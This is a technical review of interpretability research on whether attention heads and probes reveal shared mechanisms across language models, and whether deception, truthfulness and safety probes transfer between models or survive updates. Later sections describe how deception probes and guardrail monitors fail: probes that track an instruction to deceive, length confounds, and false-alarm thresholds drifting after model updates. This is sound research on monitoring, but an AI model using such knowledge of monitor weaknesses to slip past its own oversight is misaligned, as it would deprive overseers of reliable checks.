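1. *The maps are similar, so the same information is readable at a similar depth.* This holds only if the probes respond to the concept and not to a cue in the prompts, such as the word "not" in the known-unknowns questions. Depth doesn't always recur either. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares models on programming code, finds the structure of code in early layers of DeepSeek and late layers of Qwen.
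2. *The same information is readable, so the models represent the concept alike.* Probes for belief might do well in two models because one tracks which characters heard a conversation, while the other registers only whether an answer describes someone as uninformed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the probes on questions where the two properties diverge.
3. *The models represent the concept alike, so they compute with it alike.* Later layers must use the information, and use it in the same way. Two models could both track who heard what, but one might answer from this record and the other from the last fact mentioned. Only interventions can show the difference.

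No study seems to have tested all three inferences for a concept such as belief. Most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks and concerns the last inference, which researchers can test by removing heads and comparing the effects.

### Indirect object identification

The best-studied task of this kind is indirect object identification, which Venkatesh also used, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (answer: "Mary"). Researchers first worked out a mechanism for this in GPT-2 small, with three main steps:

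- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") bring this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads with these attention patterns matter in three other base models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu looked for name-mover heads by comparing how much attention $a$ the last token gives to each name:

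$$\frac{a(\text{Mary})}{\max\big(a(\text{John}_1),\, a(\text{John}_2)\big)}$$

The subscripts distinguish the two occurrences of "John". In each model, Xu chose the five heads with the highest ratios and five S-inhibition heads based on their attention to "John". Xu then replaced the outputs of each set with their averages and counted how many of 500 prompts the model still completed correctly. For these two sets, the control was ten random draws of five other heads from the same layers.

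The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The brackets give the average and standard deviation for the ten random draws.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
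| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |

All three models have heads that attend to the right name, but OLMoE is the only one where removing them clearly does more damage than removing random heads. OLMo loses almost as many points, but its drop is within one standard deviation of the control average. Pythia gains 7 points, which is also close to the result of removing random heads, so the data show that these heads weren't needed but don't show that they did harm.

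The strength of the attention pattern didn't predict its importance. A name-mover head in Pythia has the strongest pattern, with 20 times as much attention to "Mary" as to "John". The highest ratios in OLMoE and OLMo are 7.7 and 4.3.

The previous-token heads differ even more between the models. Removing them lowers Pythia's accuracy by 82 points, almost eliminating its ability, but raises accuracy in the other two models. Xu reports no ten-draw control for these heads, but general damage is unlikely to explain Pythia's loss, because removing the same heads didn't lower its accuracy on another task, completing a range of years.

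Removing the previous-token heads probably raised OLMoE's accuracy by 26 points mainly by making words other than names less likely, rather than by improving its choice between names. The intact model already scores "Mary" above "John" on 99.6% of prompts. Its accuracy is only 58.6% because other words, such as function words, often score highest.

### Why ten controls matter

Xu's first test used one random control draw per comparison. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads, that draw raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu reported the ratio of the real effect to the control effect as infinite. With ten draws, the controls lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio became 4.8. The effect remains large, but Xu's later classification of the results still lists the ratio as infinite.

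Such ratios are unstable when the control effect is close to zero. Xu gives a ratio of 34 for OLMoE's name-mover heads, based on a control average of −0.5 points. The standard error of that average is $5.1/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$ points. If the true average were one standard error lower, at −2.1, the ratio would be below 9. The distance from the controls in standard deviations is a more informative measure, and it is 3.4 for OLMoE's name-mover heads and 2.7 for OLMo's S-inhibition heads.

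Another complication is that some heads may act as backups. In Pythia, the name-mover heads may matter only when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Removing both sets lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and left the model scoring "John" slightly above "Mary" on average. But removing twice as many heads generally does more damage, and Xu doesn't report the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

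### Three more tasks

Xu repeated the procedure on three tasks and, for each task, chose the five heads with the attention pattern that the task seems to require. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the successor task, it continues a series such as the days of the week. In variable binding, it is given the places where two people live and has to output where one of them lives.

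The table shows how removing the task's five heads changes accuracy, with the average change from removing random heads in brackets. For variable binding, the bracketed figure comes from a single random draw of heads.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Successor | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| Variable binding | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

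The gain of 37 points in Pythia shows that heads can attend to the right city and still lower accuracy. A map of attention to the right city would have shown the five heads as the most promising for the task, but removing any one of them raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. They attend to the wrong city almost as much as the right one, and four of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt.

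OLMo's 81-point drop on the successor task is weaker evidence of the opposite case than it seems, because all five removed heads are in layer 0, where removing random heads caused a 58-point drop. Xu accepts that random heads from the same layer are a weak control in this case, because removing almost any heads there does damage.

For variable binding, removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). This looks like a match, so Xu overstates the differences in concluding that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main heads with a comparable effect.

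The greater-than task may be another example. Removing the heads that attend to the starting year hardly changed accuracy in OLMo or OLMoE, but it shrank the gap between the scores for valid and invalid years by 40% and 49%, respectively. These heads seem to contribute about equally in the two models, which accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the effect of removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, which reduced the score gap between "Mary" and "John" from 3.95 to 0.95.

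Xu tested only one training run of each model. In Xu's earlier experiment with six seeds, different runs of the same small design used different heads, so some of the differences between models here could come from the training run rather than the design. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and instruction-tuned models like those in Chen's study might behave differently. Still, Xu's results show that heads with the expected attention pattern can appear in several models but matter in only some of them.

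### A recurring pattern that hardly matters

Heads that attend to the right answer but aren't needed to produce it also appear in a larger comparison. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". People had solved the same kind of puzzle with icons while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements.

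Pinier and colleagues selected the 20 heads in each model whose outputs most resembled the brain recordings, then grouped these heads by the symbols they attend to. They found two recurring types, novelty heads, which attend to the symbol that occurs only once, and repetition heads, which attend to the repeated ones. When they grouped each model's heads separately, they found a novelty group in all 17 models and a repetition group in 13.

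In five of the eight puzzle patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the answer. Novelty heads therefore often attend to the answer, and in all 17 models their attention correlated with where people looked. But removing them usually hurt accuracy less than removing random heads, and at most lowered it by 0.3 points more. Removing heads selected by their measured effect on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads. Pinier's team points out that a head has to attend to something, even if its output has little influence.

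The repetition heads matter somewhat more, with a maximum extra loss of 11.2 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, the team also tested whether these heads help build a representation of the abstract pattern. They scored every head by how consistently its outputs grouped 1,200 puzzles by pattern, whether the puzzles used English words, German words or symbols. High-scoring heads are concept heads in the sense that they respond to the same pattern in different forms.

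Removing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points but left the measured concept representation intact. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the later concept heads every time. It had been reasonable to expect a connection between the two types of head, because heads that matched the repetition type more closely tended to have higher concept scores (a rank correlation of 0.45). The strongest repetition heads were also in slightly earlier layers than the strongest concept heads (median layers 28 and 33).

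Two sets of heads had related scores at similar depths, but one set wasn't supplying the other. This small-scale example shows that similar maps don't necessarily indicate a shared mechanism, and that a concept can remain fully readable while performance on the task declines.

Pinier's team ran this test in only one model, and the randomly chosen control heads matched the ablated heads in number but not in layer. Because the classifier was always right, its accuracy couldn't show a partial loss of information, although the team's other measure, how well outputs grouped by pattern, didn't fall either. If this test used 200 puzzles, as the main ablation test did, the 5.5-point difference is only 11 answers.

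### Readable but unused information

Belinkov's review gives reasons to doubt that models use everything a probe can read. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) cites Elazar and colleagues for the same point. Elazar's method, amnesic probing, resembles the experiments in Belinkov's review that remove a property from a model's internal vectors.

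If such a removal does no harm, the model may still use the information. Backup components may compensate, the information may survive in a form that the deletion missed, or the model may use it for a different task. Pinier's team tested the last possibility by removing novelty heads on eight further tasks, including ordinary prose, retrieval and copying. This did no more damage on any of them than removing random heads, which makes it less likely that the heads serve another task but can't rule it out.

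Damage from removing a head isn't always evidence of the head's role. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B translate with the same components they use for text in a single language. For each target language, the team found the ten heads that most favoured correct translations and compared removing them with removing ten random heads from the same layers. Removing the selected heads lowered translation quality in all eight languages, by about twice as much as removing the random ones.

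The team then measured how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Removing the translation heads weakened this preference in all eight languages, but removing random heads had a comparable effect, so the drop is weak evidence that grammar depends on the translation heads. In Llama, the preference fell by 0.092 on average with the translation heads removed and by 0.069 with random heads removed. In Aya, removing random heads reduced it more, by 0.045 compared with 0.026 for the translation heads.

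Brinton and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the consistent direction of the effect instead. The direction isn't much better evidence, because removing random heads also weakened the preference in seven of the eight languages in each model.

The more convincing result comes from the ten heads that most opposed correct translations. Removing them strengthened the preference for grammatical sentences by 0.179 in Llama and 0.072 in Aya, while removing random heads slightly weakened it. Some heads therefore affect both translation and grammar in both models, but the results for the heads that help translation aren't good evidence of this overlap.

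### The case for shared mechanisms

Models might share a mechanism even if they don't share heads. Tigges and colleagues followed indirect object identification through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. When the main successor head lost its role late in training, another head took over. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

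To test whether the mechanism also remained stable, the team measured how much of the effect on the answer passes through each of its steps. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed roughly constant once the mechanism had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. However, the smallest of these models didn't use duplicate-token heads. On this evidence, an algorithm can persist while the heads that carry it out change.

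This seems to conflict with Xu's finding that Pythia 1B doesn't need its name-mover heads, probably because the two studies picked different heads. Xu chose heads only by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues also required that a head copy the name and that removing it reduce the score gap between the two names. They also measured name-mover heads together with copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of repeated words. Xu's result therefore shows that attention patterns are a poor way to find the responsible heads, and Pythia may still have heads that copy the right name.

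All the models that Tigges's team studied come from one family, Pythia, with the same training data and nearly the same design. Even on this task, heads with the same role can have opposite effects on the answer in different models. Copy-suppression heads reduce performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the score of the correct name, but they improve it in Pythia, where they mostly lower the score of the wrong name.

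In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model that has no ordinary attention heads. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from both and found that most features were similar. Mamba also continues repeated sequences using a structure analogous to induction in transformers, except that it stores the information about a token one position later. Because heads can't be matched between the two designs, whatever they share must be more abstract.

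Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to detect a shared algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They do this from both sides in $n$ rounds and count how often the variant is closer. If the count is $s$, the score is

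$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If each model is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If the variant is closer only half the time, $s = n$ and the score is 1, which means the other model is as similar as the variant.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

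For indirect object identification, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the score between the families was only 0.13. This supports Tigges and colleagues' claim that the mechanism recurs across sizes of Pythia, and suggests that GPT-2 uses a different one. But the score depends on how similar the activations are overall, and models in a family share training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Comparing seeds, or models with the same data and different designs, would help separate these causes.

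### One behaviour, several circuits

Even within one model, a behaviour may not have a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into variants and searches for the circuit (the components and connections responsible for the behaviour) in each variant separately. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. In all three models tested, this failure went both ways for some pairs of indirect object identification variants. Two models could therefore appear to use different mechanisms because researchers tested them with slightly different prompts, or the same mechanism because the prompts covered only one variant.

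Circuits can also look shared because they aren't specific to a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent and important, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Most components belonged to several tasks' circuits, whether or not the tasks were related. Only circuits made of individual neurons within feed-forward blocks overlapped mainly between closely related tasks.

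Matching ablation results in two models can come from heads that many tasks use. Suppose that removing the "belief" heads lowers accuracy on belief questions by 30 points in both models. If removing the arithmetic heads lowers accuracy on those same questions by 28 points in both, then both models depend on generally useful heads, and the result is little evidence of a shared mechanism for belief. Removing random heads is not a sufficient control, because a random set will contain few of the heads that many tasks need.

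Describing mechanisms more abstractly makes it easier to find one that models share, but it also makes the finding less informative. For example, "find the name that occurs only once and output it" describes almost any model that can identify indirect objects. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, an algorithm can be matched to any model if there are no limits on how its steps may correspond to the model's activations. They also cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A claim that two models share a mechanism therefore has to specify how abstractly the mechanism is described and how its steps may correspond to the models' activations.

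### What would show a shared mechanism?

The most direct evidence would be that making the same change to the same step in each model changes the same answers. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), describes a suitable kind of experiment called an interchange intervention, which starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. For example, one step in adding two numbers might record whether to carry a one.

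The researcher runs the model on $17 + 25$, which requires a carry, and on $30 + 47$, which doesn't. Then the researcher copies only the supposed carry signal from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. This is a much more specific prediction than that removing a head will cause some damage.

Mueller's team tested such hypotheses in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They hypothesized that a model answers multiple-choice science questions by first finding the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter at that position. If so, copying the position signal between prompts with different letters and answer positions should make the model output the letter at the copied position. Using a method that learns the relevant directions from training examples, the team found that this prediction held for 88% of test cases in Gemma's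 best layer and 84% in Llama's.

This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any similarity between head maps. But the mechanism is tied to the multiple-choice format and could be the same whatever the questions are about. The carry signal was harder to find, with success rates of up to 44% in Gemma and 65% in Llama.

Similar success rates don't yet show that the same examples respond in both models. Suppose an intervention produces the predicted answer in 80% of cases in each model. If the successes were unrelated, the models would still agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for this expected agreement $p_e$:

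$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the models agree on 90% of examples, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.68)/0.32 \approx 0.69$, well above the 0 expected by chance. Some of this agreement could still arise because certain prompts are difficult for any model, so researchers should compare it with the agreement for an unrelated intervention on the same prompts.

For belief, the test could use pairs of stories that differ only in whether Gianna heard the conversation about the pets. Copying the signal for what she heard from one story into the other should change each model's answer about her belief, but not its answer about what the others said. Researchers would have to find the signal separately in each model, using stories that aren't in the test. For comparison, they would also need to copy random signals of the same size in the same layers, and signals that matter for another task.

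Chen's steering experiment did not provide this kind of evidence, because Chen made no prediction about individual answers. Mueller's team came closer and could calculate kappa from its existing runs, using only the questions that both models answered correctly before the intervention.

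## Can a probe or a choice of heads be carried to another model?

Someone who has built a probe for one model and wants to monitor another might reuse four things. Each has its own condition:

- The dataset and training procedure: the labels must also be true of the second model.
- The depth at which to look: the concept must be readable at similar relative depths in both models.
- The list of heads: a head number must refer to the same component in both.
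- The trained probe: both models must encode the concept along the same direction in the same coordinates, or there must be a way to translate one model's coordinates into the other's.

### Some labels have to be made again

A label that describes a text, such as "this answer is false", stays correct when the model changes, but one that describes a model's behaviour, such as "the model can't answer this question", has to be produced again for each model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave 4,000 factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The sets of questions that the models could not answer overlapped only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65.

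Deception labels have the same problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and produced the deceptive examples by instructing the models to deceive. In 29–41% of these examples, the model answered correctly anyway, so there may have been no deception to detect. The probes scored almost the same on these examples as on the rest, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on both groups in the 4B and 27B models. The procedure therefore works at both sizes, but the probes detect the instruction to deceive rather than successful deception.

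### Relative depth is a starting guess

Even in models from the same family, the layers that match best aren't always at the same relative depth. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025; not the Chen of the four-model study) took one layer of a small model and found the layer of a larger model in the same family whose activations correlated with it best. The midpoint of Pythia-70M matched a relative depth of 0.33 in Pythia-160M, and the midpoint of GPT-2 small matched 0.42 in GPT-2 medium. Only the Gemma-2 pair matched at nearly the same relative depth, 0.77 in the 2B model and 0.79 in the 9B model.

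The differences can be larger between families. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an existing deception probe at layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (relative depth 0.28). For two Qwen models, the researchers searched all layers again and chose layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3 32B (0.73) and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 VL 8B (0.56). They also tried ten wordings of the instructions and picked a different one for each Qwen model, which may account for some of the difference.

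A wrong guess about which layer to use may matter little if the probe reads the residual stream. When Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in each of their three models, a relative depth of 0.44 came within 0.004 AUROC of the best one on average, and scores varied little from 0.375 upward. The choice of layer matters more for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, their truthfulness vector had the greatest effect at layer 10 of 32 and almost none by layer 28.

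The four-model study found that heads in the same Llama model became less informative about most concepts from layer 17 on. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe uses the same question collection as that study's "deception" probe, but it reads the residual stream, and its performance declines little in later layers. That fits the explanation that late heads add little information because the stream already carries it.

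*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a separate deception probe on each of six layers, at fixed relative depths from 0.3 to 0.9, to avoid relying on one guess about which layer to use.

### Lists of heads stay within a lineage

A list of heads found in a base model is a reasonable first choice for its fine-tuned versions, since many heads keep their roles. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trains a probe on each head to find those that track whether an answer is faithful to the supplied context, then uses the heads that related models inherit to improve answers based on that context.

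Head numbers are arbitrary, so they don't correspond between separately trained models, including most models of different sizes in the same family. A list of heads from one model is therefore useful in another only for the layers it names.

### Why the weights don't fit

A linear probe on the residual stream has one weight for each number in a token's vector. That vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, so a probe for one model can't take the other's vectors as input.

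A probe doesn't transfer between two models just because their activation vectors have equal length, since the axes still have different meanings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes did no better than chance. A probe on a single head is even harder to transfer, because one must first find the matching head in the other model, if there is one.

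### Translating a probe with a linear map

Suppose we have a probe for model A and want to use it on model B. We run both models on the same texts, which need no labels, and save the stream of each at a chosen layer and token. Then we fit a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$ that predict A's activations from B's:

$$\min_{M,\,b} \; \sum_x \lVert h_A(x) - M h_B(x) - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert_F^2$$

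The last term, with strength $\alpha$, discourages large entries in $M$ and so limits overfitting. If the prediction is good, we can substitute it into the probe's score:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (M h_B + b) = (M^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b$$

The translated probe has weights $M^\top w$ and reads B's activations directly. For example, let A have two numbers per token and B three, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

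The translated weights are (3, 2, −3) and the constant is 1. If B's activation for a message is (2, 1, 1), the map predicts an activation of (3, 1) for A. The original probe scores that prediction as 3 + 3 = 6, and the translated probe gives B's activation the same score, 6 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 6.

A steering vector needs a different rule from a probe because it changes the activations instead of reading them. We fit a second map, from A to B, and multiply the vector by its matrix. For example, suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, but with the first one ten times larger. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) in B, while the probe weights (1, 1) become (0.1, 1). These two directions are 79 degrees apart.

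Carrying a probe to another model with the wrong rule can remove most of its advantage over chance. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of that advantage, compared with 86–91% under the correct rule.

### How well do translated probes work?

Sadeghi and Becker provide the most direct evidence on transfer between families. They fitted maps between their three models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, then used the maps to transfer truthfulness and sentiment probes in 12 combinations of concept, source and target. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. The targets' own probes score 0.96 to 0.98, so the translated ones score roughly 0.87 to 0.94. One setting of each source probe depended on labelled data from the target, but the best settings were similar in all three models,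 so this probably made little difference.

AUROC understates the loss because it changes little when two classes are already far apart. The translated probes kept only 65–79% of the distance between the two classes' scores, measured in standard deviations.

Steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. This was less than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 combinations by AUROC, and in 9 by the stricter measure. Some of the loss in steering effect may come from the maps, which fit the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral ones. The 12 combinations share three models, so the tests are far from independent.

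Chen, Merullo and colleagues used general web text to fit maps between the activations of models in the same family. A probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate, on average over eight classification datasets, as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering vectors for the response language worked between Gemma-2 2B and 9B for some languages but poorly for others.

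The team also transferred sparse autoencoder features between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Some features for meaning transferred well, but others hardly transferred at all. Transfer may therefore be unreliable for concepts such as belief or deception, which depend on meaning.

Several other studies moved only steering vectors:

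- Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used linear maps to steer large models with vectors from small ones.
- *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) did the same between different models, and found that one map could serve several concepts.
- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) needed no paired activations. It fitted the map on the vectors with which two models score possible next words, and used it to steer Llama3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models. In most cases the effects followed a similar trend to the original ones.

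Sadeghi and Becker also cite work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who carried interventions between models with a learned mapping for each pair.

### Could the map learn the task?

A map fitted on labelled deceptive and honest texts could learn to separate them even if the two models represented deception differently. Fitting the map on neutral, unlabelled text largely prevents this. *PRISM* (2026), which transfers interventions from small models to larger models in the same family that can call external tools, takes the same precaution by fitting its map only on benign inputs.

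The drawback is that the map may not capture the concept. Each row of the matrix from Llama-3.1-8B to another model has 4,096 coefficients, so Sadeghi and Becker's 12,800 texts supply about three examples per coefficient. If few of these texts involve the concept, they provide little information about its direction.

Neutral text also doesn't protect against a flaw in the original probe. If the probe detects the word "today" instead of urgency, the translated version will probably detect "today" in the second model, and the successful transfer will look like evidence that the two models share a representation of urgency.

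### Anchors instead of maps

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They describe each text by how far its activations are from those of 300 to 600 fixed texts, called anchors:

$$R(x) = \big[\, s(x, a_1), \dots, s(x, a_k) \,\big], \qquad s(x, a) = \arccos \frac{g(x) \cdot g(a)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(a) \rVert}$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the residual streams of all layers into one long vector, so layers don't have to be matched between models. Each model produces $k$ angles in the same order, whatever its size, so a probe trained on one model's angles can then be used on another's. Rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't change the angles. Setting up a new model takes one pass over the anchors and requires no labels.

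The table shows average AUROC as a percentage. For the carried probes, the researchers chose the source model by its performance on other models, without using labels from the target model.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
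| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

The MMLU result is weaker evidence about truth than it looks. The question offers two options, and the probe reads the model just before it answers. If the model usually picks the right option, a probe can do well by detecting which one it is about to pick. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for such choices transfer almost perfectly, and that truth probes transfer better to models that answer more accurately.

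Results for different sizes of Llama support the same conclusion. A probe trained on the 1B model scored 68.2% on that model but 94.8% on the 70B model. This improvement is hard to explain if the probe detects truth, but it would be expected if the probe detects which option the model prefers, because the 70B model prefers the right option far more often.

Transfer also fails in ways that are hard to predict. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B's own probe worked well, but every probe from another model scored near chance. On GPT-OSS-20B, probes for correct maths solutions scored 52.4% when carried over from another model and about 78.5% when trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself. Detecting such a failure requires labels from the target model.

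*Rift* (2026) applied the anchor method to deception, using 48 neutral prompts and one layer at a relative depth of 0.65. It reports that a deception probe transfers across model families. However, the prompts that elicited lies averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8, so a probe could separate them by length. After the researchers padded the honest prompts to equal length, the results across families were mixed. The evidence for transfer across families is therefore weaker for deception than for sentiment.

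### Fine-tuning and updates

A fine-tuned model has the same axes as its base model, at least at the start of tuning, so a probe trained on the base model can be used on it without translation. How well the probe works depends on the update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested unchanged probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after two kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, and lowered AUROC to below 0.70 in about one case in seven.

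How often probes had large drops also depended on the concept. Probes for private information had them in 57% of cases, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe had them in 8%. The information was usually still in the updated model, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Most of the original probes also recovered after Duan used unlabelled texts to map the new activations back to the old ones. For private information, the AUROC was 0.855 before the update and 0.853 to 0.861 after this mapping.

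A monitor can behave differently after a model update even if its AUROC stays the same. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank texts, while a monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a fixed threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but the number of alarms goes up.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases.

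Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the problem without new labels in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. Realigning the activations with a fitted linear map, as in Duan's repair, preserved the ranking but left the share of false alarms too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case tested.

Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B that found similar results for tuning a base model. Tuning preserved the rankings but shifted the threshold. Updates to an already tuned model shifted the threshold less than updates to the base model did.

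### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that independently trained networks may converge as they become more capable. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that large networks may approach a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, two texts that are close together in one model's activations should also be close together in another's.

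The transfer experiments give this some support. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, maps that could only rotate activations, not stretch them, transferred probes about as well as unrestricted maps in 10 of 12 combinations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) similarly finds that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts and tests it by steering with others.

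Measuring convergence directly is harder, because chance similarity grows with model size. Take two unrelated models whose activations are pure noise with $d$ independent numbers per text. With $n$ texts, their expected CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

For 1,000 texts, that is 0.50 at a width of 1,000 and 0.80 at a width of 4,000. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions, but it still makes larger models look more alike, as the hypothesis predicts. Depth adds to the effect because a 32-layer and a 48-layer model have 1,536 pairs of layers, and the best of that many scores will be high partly by chance.

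*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for both by shuffling which of one model's activations belongs to which text. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how similar two models would score if they shared nothing about the texts. With 199 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the real score has to be among the 10 highest of the 200 scores (the 199 shuffled ones and the real one). If researchers report the best pair of layers, they also have to take the best pair from every shuffle. The paper then retests the hypothesis with the corrected scores. Reports of convergence without such a correction are hard to interpret, especially if they compare models of different sizes.

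Even if two models' representations converged perfectly, their heads might not match. Suppose the three heads of a layer together add (6, 0) to the stream for urgent messages and (−6, 0) for others. In one model, a single head adds the whole amount, while in another, each head adds a third of it. The streams and any similarity scores based on them are identical, but one head map has a single bright cell and the other has three. If the feed-forward part of the layer added the same vector instead, the head map would have no bright cells.

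### Choosing a monitor for a new model

The dataset and procedure are worth keeping, once any labels that describe behaviour have been checked. Everything else is easy to redo, since a linear probe takes little computing power compared with running the model. A translated or anchored probe is mainly useful when there are no labelled examples for the new model, for instance because the data are private, but testing it would still require a few labelled examples.

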